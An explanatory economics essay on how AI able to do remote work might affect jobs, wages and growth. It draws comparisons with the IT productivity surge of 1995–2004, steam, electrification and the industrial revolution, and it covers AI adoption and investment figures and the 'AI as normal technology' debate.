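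Richard Baldwin, a trade economist, predicted in *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) that office workers in rich countries would face competition from software that could do office tasks and, at the same time, from "telemigrants", people who live in poorer countries and work remotely for foreign firms. He expected machine translation to let many more foreigners compete, and thought the remaining work would mostly require people to be in the same room. He was right about the software, but it now competes with the telemigrants too. In Anthropic's interviews with its customers, overseas contractors were among the first to lose work.

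### Countries that sell remote work

When a country exports remote services, AI's displacement and productivity effects can fall on different countries. If an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, Filipino workers lose their wages, while the insurer and its customers get the savings and spend most of them in America. The builders and nurses whose pay rises as a result are mostly American.

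The Philippines is more exposed than India relative to its size. Its industry association counted about 1.8 million outsourcing workers in 2024 and revenue of about $38 billion, roughly 8% of the country's output. Nasscom, the Indian industry association, reports that India's technology and outsourcing firms employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025 and exported services worth more than $220 billion, close to 6% of output. These jobs are only about 4% of employment in the Philippines and 1% in India, but they pay well by local standards and bring in foreign currency.

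Low pay gives overseas workers some protection. If AI costs $5 an hour to run and check, a client that pays $12 an hour for a worker in Manila saves $7 an hour by switching, while one that pays $30 for a worker in Ohio saves $25. But the overseas worker's tasks are often easier to hand over to AI, because the client already has written instructions for them.

Indian firms could also earn money by installing and supervising AI for foreign clients, though this would probably take fewer people than doing the work themselves. Many Filipino nurses and carers already work abroad, so if cheap AI raised pay for in-person work in rich countries, Filipinos could share in the gain, provided those countries let them in.

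### Would entry-level office jobs go first?

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. That year Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in America. Amodei sells AI, so he benefits if customers believe it is that capable, though few companies would want their product associated with mass unemployment.

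The two parts of his forecast don't fit together well. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was a little over 4% when he spoke. For unemployment to reach 10% to 20%, roughly 10 to 27 million more people would have to be out of work. About 60 million Americans have jobs they could do from home. If a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of them would put 6 million people out of work and raise unemployment to about 8%, even if none of them found another job. Unemployment of 10% or more would require large job losses among experienced workers too.

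Junior workers have reason to worry anyway. They tend to get well-defined tasks that a senior colleague checks, and AI does best on those. Firms also find it easier not to hire people than to dismiss them. In France, however, vacancies for experienced workers have weakened about as much as those for beginners.

Experienced workers could lose more than newer ones once AI can do their jobs equally well, because, as Korinek and Suh note, they have invested the most in the skills that machines overtake. A 24-year-old bookkeeper can retrain as an electrician and work for 40 years, whereas a 55-year-old tax lawyer would give up a much higher salary and have little time to work back up to it.

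Cutting junior jobs could also create a shortage of senior staff later. In the accountant example, the tasks left for a person were judging bad debts and dealing with the auditor, which people usually learn by spending years keeping the books. A firm that hires no juniors saves money now but relies on other firms to train its future seniors, or on AI learning to do the senior work before the current staff retire.

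## What did the internet do to the economy, and how does it compare?

Computers and the internet changed nearly every office job within a working lifetime. From roughly 1995 to 2004, US output per hour grew about twice as fast as before, and then growth fell back to its old pace. The part of that surge that economists credit to information technology (IT) raised output per hour by perhaps 7% to 9%, far less than the 50% to 150% gain that seems plausible if AI could do remote work.

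### Is the internet a general-purpose technology?

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. They argued that a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, drive whole eras of economic growth. These technologies are used in many industries, have a lot of room to improve, and make research and development in other industries more productive.

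The internet passes all three tests. Almost every industry uses it. A 10-megabyte file took over 20 minutes to download on a 1990s telephone modem and now takes under a second on an ordinary home connection. Firms have also created inventions that depend on it, such as video streaming and ride-hailing. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the internet alongside steam engines and electricity, though some economists treat it as one part of a longer computer age.

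Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also gave a reason such technologies might spread too slowly. Few people would pay for fast internet connections before there was video to watch, and few firms would make video for people with slow connections. Each side's investment benefits the other, so both invest less than would be best for the economy.

The tests for a general-purpose technology don't set a minimum effect on growth. A technology can spread everywhere, keep improving and inspire many inventions while raising growth only modestly, as the internet did. AI is probably a general-purpose technology, but we can't infer from that how much it would add to output.

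### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet growth in US labour productivity had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1947 and 1973 (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007, *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*) to about 1.5%. This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

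Part of the explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. As in the formula for TFP, the amount a type of equipment adds to growth is its share of national income times how fast its quantity grows. If computers account for 1% of income and firms have 20% more of them each year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth. If their share reaches 3%, the same increase adds 0.6 points. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, had found that IT added only modestly to growth up to the early 1990s.

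### The surge of 1995 to 2004

By 2000 Oliner and Sichel had changed their answer. US labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in 1991–95 and 2.6% in 1996–99, and in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) they credited IT with about two thirds of the increase. They counted two effects. Firms gave their workers a lot more computers, software and communications equipment, and the makers of computers and chips became much more efficient.

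Jorgenson and colleagues made a similar calculation for a longer period. The table adds the two effects together.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Points due to IT | IT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–95 | 1.5% | 0.65 | 43% |
| 1995–2000 | 2.7% | 1.6 | 59% |
| 2000–06 | 2.5% | 0.95 | 38% |

Growth stayed high after the technology crash of 2000, but IT contributed less to it. Jorgenson and colleagues then projected growth of about 2.4% a year for the following decade, and the actual rate was about half that. Even careful economists with good data on a technology can badly misjudge growth after a surge.

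Output per hour grew 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.1% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.6% again from 2004 to 2012, according to a 2013 study by Oliner and Sichel with David Byrne. Nine years of faster growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the slower rate. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel credit IT with about half of the speed-up, which means it raised output per hour by about 7%. Oliner and Sichel's earlier estimate, that IT caused two thirds of the speed-up, would make the gain about 9%.

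These methods assume that equipment adds as much to output as it costs to use. If a firm bought servers for a website that nobody visited, the calculation would still count them as adding to output. But it leaves out gains from reorganising a business around computers, as when a retailer uses sales data to restock its shelves.

It also doesn't separate the internet from other computing. Online sales were only about 2% of US retail sales in 2004, and the iPhone came out in 2007. The internet became part of much of daily life after the surge had ended, so office computers, software and better chips probably caused most of the surge.

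In 2000 Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued that some of the speed-up in productivity growth was just an effect of the economic boom, and that the rest came mostly from factories making computers and other durable goods, about 12% of the economy. This looked too pessimistic when productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, including in retail and wholesale trade. But his later view, that the surge was a one-time gain because offices could replace paper and filing cabinets with computers only once, has held up well. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he puts total factor productivity growth at 1.89% a year for 1920–70, 0.57% for 1970–94, 1.03% for 1994–2004 and 0.40% for 2004–14.

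The surge in productivity growth ended several years before the 2008 financial crisis. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, shows this in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*. Using data on industries and states, he also found that the housing and finance bubble wasn't responsible. The slowdown was in industries that make IT or use a lot of it, as we would expect if their exceptional gains had run out. He estimates that underlying growth had returned to roughly its 1973–95 pace.

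The surge was therefore a level effect. It lasted about nine years although computers kept improving and the internet kept spreading.

### Why the gains may have come late

Another explanation of the Solow paradox is that firms spent years preparing to use computers well, and that the statistics didn't count what they were building. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve.

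Suppose a mail-order firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million a year, or $100,000 per employee. It decides to move its orders online. For two years, ten employees stop serving customers to redesign the warehouse, clean up the customer records and train everyone else.

| | Employees serving customers | Employees rebuilding | Measured output per employee | Output including the rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
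| Before | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Statisticians don't count better procedures or trained staff as investment, as they would a new warehouse. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%, while the true gain is 10%. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the missing investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and machines cost, the difference may reflect procedures and skills it has built up. After adding in such investment linked to computers and software, they estimated that US TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap built up over thirty years, official figures understated TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year. But weak competition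 or too much optimism can also raise share prices, so the true gap may be smaller.

Dünya's *Citi'den yapay zekâ uyarısı* reports that in October 2026 Nathan Sheets, Citi's chief economist, noted that large AI investment had not yet led to a comparable rise in productivity. The newspaper explains this with the J-curve. That explanation is reasonable, but the effect is probably small. Unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If firms' unrecorded spending on adapting to AI had risen from nothing to 1% of GDP in three years, measured growth would be a third of a percentage point too low each year.

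A J-curve also can't be identified from its first half, because the mail-order firm's figures for its two years of rebuilding would be the same if the software turned out to be useless.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services, so it mostly leaves out free services. A driver who used to buy a $30 road atlas every year and now uses free maps on a phone is better off, but GDP is $30 lower. The advertising that pays for the maps doesn't make up the difference, because statisticians treat it as a cost to the advertiser, like paper or electricity.

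Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis tried to measure the missing value by asking people how much money they would need to give up an online service. In a 2019 study with Felix Eggers, they offered to pay Facebook users to stop using it for a month. They carried out the choices of one in every 200 participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In a separate survey without real payments, the median American wanted $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $8,414 without email and $3,648 without online maps.

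The large figures are hard to take literally. They come from hypothetical questions, and they can't be added together because someone who lost one service would rely more on the others. People would also demand a great deal of money to give up running water or antibiotics, whose full value GDP leaves out too. The Facebook estimate is more reliable and leads to a smaller number. In later work, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues calculated that including Facebook's free benefits would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2017.

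Free digital services made people better off than GDP suggests, but productivity growth still slowed after 2004. Syverson estimated in 2017 that the slowdown had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output by 2015, and that the measured benefits of digital services were far too small to account for it.

GDP will also miss the value of free AI services. If a tenant gets good legal advice from a free chatbot, GDP does not rise, and it falls if she would otherwise have paid a lawyer. This gap would probably matter less for AI that does the work of remote employees, because firms would pay for it and sell what it produced.

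### How fast people have taken up AI

Generative AI spread much faster than the internet did. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it within two years of ChatGPT's launch, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. The figures come from a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Each period starts with the technology's first mass-market product, which for computers was the IBM PC of 1981.

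In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that workers had taken up AI for their jobs only about as fast as they took up the PC. The researchers' tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* give more recent figures.

| US adults aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
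|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Use it for work (employed adults) | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work in the past week (employed adults) | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours spent using it | About 4.1% | 6.3% |

The 61.8% figure dates from three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. At about the same point for the internet, the end of 1998, roughly a third of Americans were using it, according to the Census Bureau, which also counted children and pensioners.

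AI has spread faster than the internet did partly because many people already had computers and internet access. Getting online in 1995 meant buying a computer for well over $1,000 and paying for a connection, whereas people could try ChatGPT in 2022 by opening a web page.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as an AI user. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, at least a fifth of workers use AI in 75% of occupations, but only about 60% of workers use it even for the most common purposes, such as reading technical documents. The share of work hours spent using AI, 6.3%, is more relevant to output than the share of people who use it, 61.8%, and it rose by only about two points in nearly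 two years.

Adoption of chatbots is also weak evidence about how quickly firms would adopt AI that could do whole jobs. An employee can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, but giving a job to AI usually requires a decision by management, and possibly new contracts and legal advice.

### Investment compared with the telecoms boom

Telephone and cable companies spent heavily on networks in the late 1990s. Their capital spending reached $120 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of GDP, according to a 2004 study cited by Noahpinion. Whether AI spending has already passed that peak depends on what we count.

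| Estimate | What it includes | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, early 2026 | AI data centres, chips and networks in the United States | 0.8% |
| Slok, 2025 | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.4% |
| Citi, 2026 | US investment in AI | About 1.5% |
| Slok, forecast for 2027–29 | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | About 3% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, projected average for 2025–32 | US data centres with their chips and power supply | 3.6% |

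*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, gives the lowest figure and counts only computer spending above its earlier trend. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok 2026) uses company totals, which include data centres abroad and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. So AI investment inside the United States in 2026 was probably near the telecoms peak, not far above it. It would clearly pass that peak if the forecasts came true.

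The telecoms figure also covers only part of the 1990s boom, since companies outside telecoms were buying a lot of computers and software too (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Total US investment in information equipment and software was above 4% of GDP in 2000, so AI's share looks less exceptional by comparison. According to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*, data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT launched, but private productive investment stayed flat relative to GDP because firms spent less on other things.

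Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects the largest boom of all, with total spending of about $10.3 trillion by 2032. He estimates that AI companies would need annual revenue of about $3.7 trillion by then to earn the expected return, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. For comparison, Americans who could do their whole job from home earn about $6 trillion a year. The revenue would come from customers around the world, and some of it would pay for things that no employee does now. Still, that much revenue is hard to imagine unless AI takes over a lot of paid work or makes the people who do it much more productive.

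If AI doesn't bring in the expected revenue, the investment would leave less behind than was left after the telecoms crash. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their optical fibre stayed in the ground and later carried cheap internet traffic for decades. About two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which loses most of its value within several years. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

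### Better tools or more workers?

The internet made it cheap to send information. An accountant could send a client's accounts across the country in seconds, and later she could do so from home, but each set of accounts still took hours of her time. The internet also let American firms hire people in places like Bangalore and Manila, but it didn't add to the number of workers in the world, whereas AI past the remote-work threshold would.

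If the internet had made every remote worker 20% more productive, Barnett's formula with σ = 0.5 would give a 6% rise in output, close to the 7% to 9% that economists credit to IT in the surge. In the formula, the hundredfold increase in remote work raised output by 89%.

A sceptic can answer that every labour-saving tool adds workers in this sense. If a spreadsheet lets one bookkeeper do the work of five, the firm has in effect gained four bookkeepers. The internet also replaced people outright. For example, the number of American travel agents roughly halved between 2000 and the mid-2010s. On this view, AI might be a bigger change than the spreadsheet but of the same kind.

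The arithmetic mostly supports the sceptic on output. Suppose AI remained a tool but made every remote worker five times as productive, which is the limit in the accountant example if nobody has to check the AI's work. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, output would rise by 37%, compared with 52% from an unlimited supply of AI workers. More than two thirds of the gain would therefore come before AI could replace anyone completely.

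AI that can do a whole job would affect pay differently than computers did. The New Republic notes that computers increased demand for the jobs that relied on them, because a computer was useless without someone to operate it. A bookkeeper with a very good tool can still charge for the work the tool can't do. Firms might need fewer bookkeepers, but they would have to pay the remaining ones enough to keep them. Once AI can do the whole job, a bookkeeper can't charge much more than the AI costs.

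## What did the industrial revolution do to the economy, and how does it compare?

The industrial revolution began in Britain around 1760, when manufacturers started to move from hand tools and firewood to machinery and coal. British output per person grew by about 0.3% a year in the six decades before 1760 and by 1.3% a year from 1830 to 1870. Growth stayed well above its old rate for most of the next two centuries, whereas the internet surge in American productivity faded after nine years. People who expect AI to raise the growth rate permanently therefore compare it with the industrial revolution. The comparison also suggests that AI's effects could be slow to arrive, because the new machines took decades to make much difference.

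### A slow start

Economic historians once thought that growth took off quickly. In the 1980s Nick Crafts and Knick Harley separately found a flaw in the standard index of industrial output. Its data covered only 56% of industry, and its compiler had scaled up every series in proportion to cover the rest. This gave cotton and iron, which grew much faster than other industries, almost twice their proper weight. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) later built up annual figures from harvests, industrial production and services, and broadly confirmed the slower growth that Crafts and Harley had found.

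| Growth per year | Total output, Crafts and Harley | Total output, Broadberry and colleagues | Output per head, Broadberry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.69% | 0.66% | 0.31% |
| 1760–80 | 0.64% | 0.83% | 0.20% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.57% | 0.57% |
| 1801–30 | 1.90% | 1.59% | 0.16% |
| 1830–70 | Not estimated | 2.49% | 1.31% |

Growth rates measured between single years can mislead, because one bad harvest changes the result. Using decade averages, output per head grew by 0.41% a year from the 1800s to the 1830s, instead of 0.16%. On that basis, it rose by about a third between the 1760s and the 1830s. An economy growing by 2% a year per head, roughly the American rate over the past century, would grow by that much in 14 years.

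Britain's achievement looks larger once we allow for population growth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that population growth rose from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Earlier economies could sustain population growth of only a little under 0.5% a year before wages fell, because more people had to live off the same land. Crafts calculates that the additional people would once have cut real wages by about 25%, but by 1820 real wages had risen by about 12%. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, finds that output per head grew slightly faster after the Black Death than in the first half of the 19th century, but that was because the plague left fewer people to share the land.

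Growth also started before the famous inventions. In *When Did Growth Begin*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated English productivity from wages and population, and found no growth before 1600. Productivity then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade, still only about 0.5% a year, from 1810 to 1860.

Because growth continued for more than two centuries, British output per head is now more than ten times its 1760 level. The population is about eight times as large, so total output has risen around a hundredfold.

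### Why steam took 80 years

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. Steam power did not match water power until around 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures steam's effect on output per worker with the method Oliner and Sichel used for computers. In 1800–30, income from steam engines was 0.4% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so the extra engines added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. Crafts then added the savings from cheaper power. For example, between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower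 in use, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.8% of GDP, which added 0.05 points a year over the 40 years.

| Points added to yearly growth in output per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam mattered most 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water wheels in most places. Engines before Watt's used about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, Watt's used 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century used 5. High pressure required stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly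 any.

By this measure, steam never added as much to yearly growth as information technology (IT) did in America in 1974–90, when IT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computers, which Crafts thinks raised the IT figure by almost 0.2 points. Without that adjustment, IT's contribution would still be larger than steam's in its best two decades.

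His method leaves out knock-on effects, such as steamships allowing countries to specialise or cheap power allowing factories to cluster in cities. Like the effects he counted, these were probably larger after 1850, so including them would increase steam's estimated contribution but wouldn't make it come earlier.

### Electric motors and the factories built for them

In a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to suggest an explanation for the Solow paradox. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took until around 1920 for their share to reach about half.

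In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Engineers built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and put the machines that needed the most power nearest the engine. If a shaft broke, every machine it drove stopped.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. This saved some coal, but the building and the order of work stayed the same. Later they gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, they could build on one floor, with lighter roofs and better lighting, and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also stop one machine without stopping the others.

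Owners had little reason to tear down working factories, so the new layouts spread mostly as firms built new plants. American manufacturing productivity grew exceptionally fast in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David credited electric motors with roughly half of the acceleration.

Factories first used electric motors as drop-in replacements for steam engines, much as Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would replace an employee. If AI followed the same course, firms would save money quickly by putting AI into existing jobs but would gain more later, after reorganising the work. The quick saving could be much larger than it was in factories, because power was only a few per cent of a typical factory's costs, whereas pay is most of what an accounting firm spends.

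### What happened to the hand-loom weavers

The best-known losers were the people who wove cotton cloth on hand looms, usually at home. Machines helped them at first and later ruined them. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late 18th century, and because nobody had a good mechanical loom yet, manufacturers needed many more weavers. A skilled weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week around 1800. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so many people took it up, and by the 1820s there were roughly 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers.

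Hand-loom weavers' pay fell long before power looms replaced them. By about 1820 it had dropped by more than half, though Britain had only some 14,000 power looms. Newcomers to the trade had driven earnings down, and mill owners then had less reason to buy power looms because weavers would work for so little. By the 1830s many weavers earned 6 or 7 shillings a week, and Britain had about 100,000 power looms. By 1850 it had 250,000, and perhaps 40,000 cotton hand-loom weavers remained.

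Mechanised spinning greatly increased demand for weavers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo would call a strong productivity effect, and the power loom then displaced them. The same could happen to remote workers. Demand for accountants, for example, could rise while AI does only some of their tasks and fall once it can do them all.

AI that did the work of remote workers would affect a much larger share of workers than the decline of hand-loom weaving did. The cotton weavers were about 4% of British workers at their peak, and their trade took some 30 years to collapse. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of American jobs can be done from home.

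### Did wages fall behind output?

Friedrich Engels described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845 and blamed industrialists who were getting rich at the workers' expense. Allen (2009) calls the decades when wages lagged behind output per worker "Engels' pause". By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%.

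Allen's explanation is that the new methods required a lot of capital, including factories, machines and housing for the growing towns. Capital was scarce at first, so its owners earned more. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th, and profits rose from 20% of national income to over 40%. Capitalists invested part of those profits. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages started to grow as fast as output. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios for AI, wages also depend on whether investment keeps up with technology.

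The figures are disputed. Crafts found in 2020 that the 46% should be 39% by Allen's own method. He also points out that the 12% comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, while Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18%. Others think wages grew much faster.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's own index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
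| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

In newer data, output per worker rose 38%. By Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's wage estimate, there was hardly any pause in wage growth, and by Clark's, wages outgrew output. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either to Allen's index, which he uses. The best estimate of the gap between output and wage growth is probably about 20 percentage points, compared with the 34 that made the pause famous.

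Crafts disagrees more sharply with Allen about who got the money. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60%. Labour's share could hold up while living standards barely improved because workers didn't buy what they made. Suppose a mill pays a weaver £30 a year to make 60 bolts of cloth that sell for £1 each, so she gets half. A better loom doubles her output to 120 bolts, and the price halves to 10 shillings. She still makes £60 worth of cloth and still gets half, but her £30 buys no more bread than before, so her living standard barely changes. Much of the gain went to people who bought the cheaper cloth, many of them abroad.

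Similarly, if AI made software and insurance cheap while rent and childcare stayed expensive, workers could keep their share of national income and still feel no better off.

Population growth is the other disputed cause. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute stagnant wages to the rapid growth in the number of workers, and the pause in wage growth disappeared when Allen ran his model without population growth. This makes the pause a less direct warning about machines. But AI past the remote-work threshold would also add workers, all of them in remote jobs, and far faster than the British population grew in the early 19th century (1.4% a year).

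Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of new technology cutting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere" than the industrial revolution. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises his later work on AI, past revolutions changed which jobs people did but did not cause a massive fall in employment. The new jobs did little to help weavers who were already 50 when the mills opened.

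### A change in the growth rate itself

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI replaced people in most kinds of work, the closest precedents would be the industrial revolution and the beginning of farming. Some researchers have tried to find a pattern in those two events and extend it into the future.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason that growth should speed up as the population rises. Every person has some chance of thinking of a useful idea, and everyone can use the idea once it exists. More people therefore produce more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. Kremer found that growth did speed up as the population rose, in estimates going back a million years, until about the 1960s.

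Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the same history as a series of jumps in growth. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years or less in the industrial era. He estimated that after another jump of that size, output might double in a week to a month.

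David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. In 2020 he reported that output on the model's central path became infinite around 2047. He knew this was impossible, but took it as a sign that the world economy might be less stable than its steady recent growth suggests.

These series have serious weaknesses. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so researchers usually estimate it by guessing the population and assuming that most people lived near subsistence. This means the theory is partly built into the early data. Even for medieval England, which has unusually good records, Bouscasse and colleagues can't tell zero productivity growth from the very slow growth that Kremer's data imply. Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay that the evidence fits a single change around the industrial revolution about as well as a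 steady acceleration.

Recent growth also goes against the pattern. World output grew by around 5% a year in the 1960s and has since grown by closer to 3%, even though the world is now several times richer. Kremer's mechanism stopped working because people in rich countries chose to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people.

AI could restore the mechanism, since firms could use extra output to build more AI workers. That is a good reason to take faster growth seriously, but it is based on the economics of AI, not the ancient data. The mechanism would also require AI to do nearly all work, not just remote work.

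### Cheap muscle and cheap thought

Coal and steam made the economy less limited by land. Before coal, people got heat from wood and much of their power from horses that ate hay, and growing wood and hay took land. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to land becoming less important, and a smaller share to faster productivity growth. AI would add labour instead of energy, and would need a lot of electricity.

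We can still use steam to test what happens when one kind of work becomes very cheap. A labourer can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower, so Britain's 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1907 could do the heavy work of almost 100 million labourers, about five for every British worker. In a Lancashire mill in 1910, one horsepower cost about £4 a year, while the ten labourers needed to match it would have cost around £600.

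British output per head had roughly tripled since 1760, and steam was only one of the causes. This suggests that a huge supply of mechanical power raised output much less than proportionally, because people still had to decide what to make and tend the machines. AI that does remote work could run into the opposite limit, since people would still have to do physical work such as laying bricks. The figures are rough, though, and steam replaced water wheels and horses as well as people.

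Manual workers displaced by machines could also move into new jobs, because factories and railways needed clerks, inspectors and managers, whose work machines couldn't do. People displaced from remote work would mostly have to move into manual work instead.

AI is spreading through the economy much faster than steam did. British steam power grew about 4.6-fold between 1800 and 1830. The total computing power of AI chips grows that much in about 15 months, at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 3.3-fold a year. The delay before a new technology affects the economy has also shortened, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity, and Crafts thought IT's effect had come quickly by comparison. But three technologies are too few to predict how long AI will take.

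The industrial revolution's effects may have lasted because it changed how people invent things. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the essence of the industrial revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention". AI that did research could have lasting effects for the same reason, even if its direct savings on office work were modest.

### Ten times bigger and ten times faster?

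Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution – and maybe 10 times faster". Between 1760 and 1850, British output per head rose by about 60%. If AI brought the same gain ten times faster, output per head would rise by about 5% a year for nine years. That growth rate is unusual for a rich country, but the 60% total is close to the lower end of the 50% to 150% gain that seems plausible from AI that does remote work.

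A change that was also ten times bigger would raise output per person about sevenfold in nine years, or 24% a year. Hassabis may have meant something other than output, such as the effect on science or on how people live, which would make the claim hard to check.

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He has also suggested that the economy could grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period. China managed about 10% a year for three decades, but it was adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. The United States grew by more than 15% a year, but only from 1941 to 1943, when it put idle workers and factories to work on the war.

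If Barnett's tenfold rise in American output happened within a decade, it would be faster than the growth of either Britain or China. Britain's total output took nearly 130 years, until the late 1880s, to reach ten times its 1760 level. China's took about 25 years from 1978 to grow tenfold, by its official figures. No large economy has come close to growing tenfold in a decade. The closest precedent is Equatorial Guinea, whose output rose more than tenfold in the decade after companies found large oil fields offshore in the mid-1990s. But it had only about half a million people, and it relied on foreign companies for equipment and sold its oil abroad.

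## Would AI that does remote work be a normal technology?

Steam power took about 80 years to have its largest effect on British growth, and electric motors took about 40 to transform American factories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades too, however fast its abilities improve. Their critics think an AI system that could do a whole remote job would skip the slowest part of adoption, because firms already know how to take on a remote employee.

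### Four stages, each with its own speed

The word "normal" makes the Princeton view sound more modest than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By "normal," they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, rather than something like a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if readers had understood the contrast.

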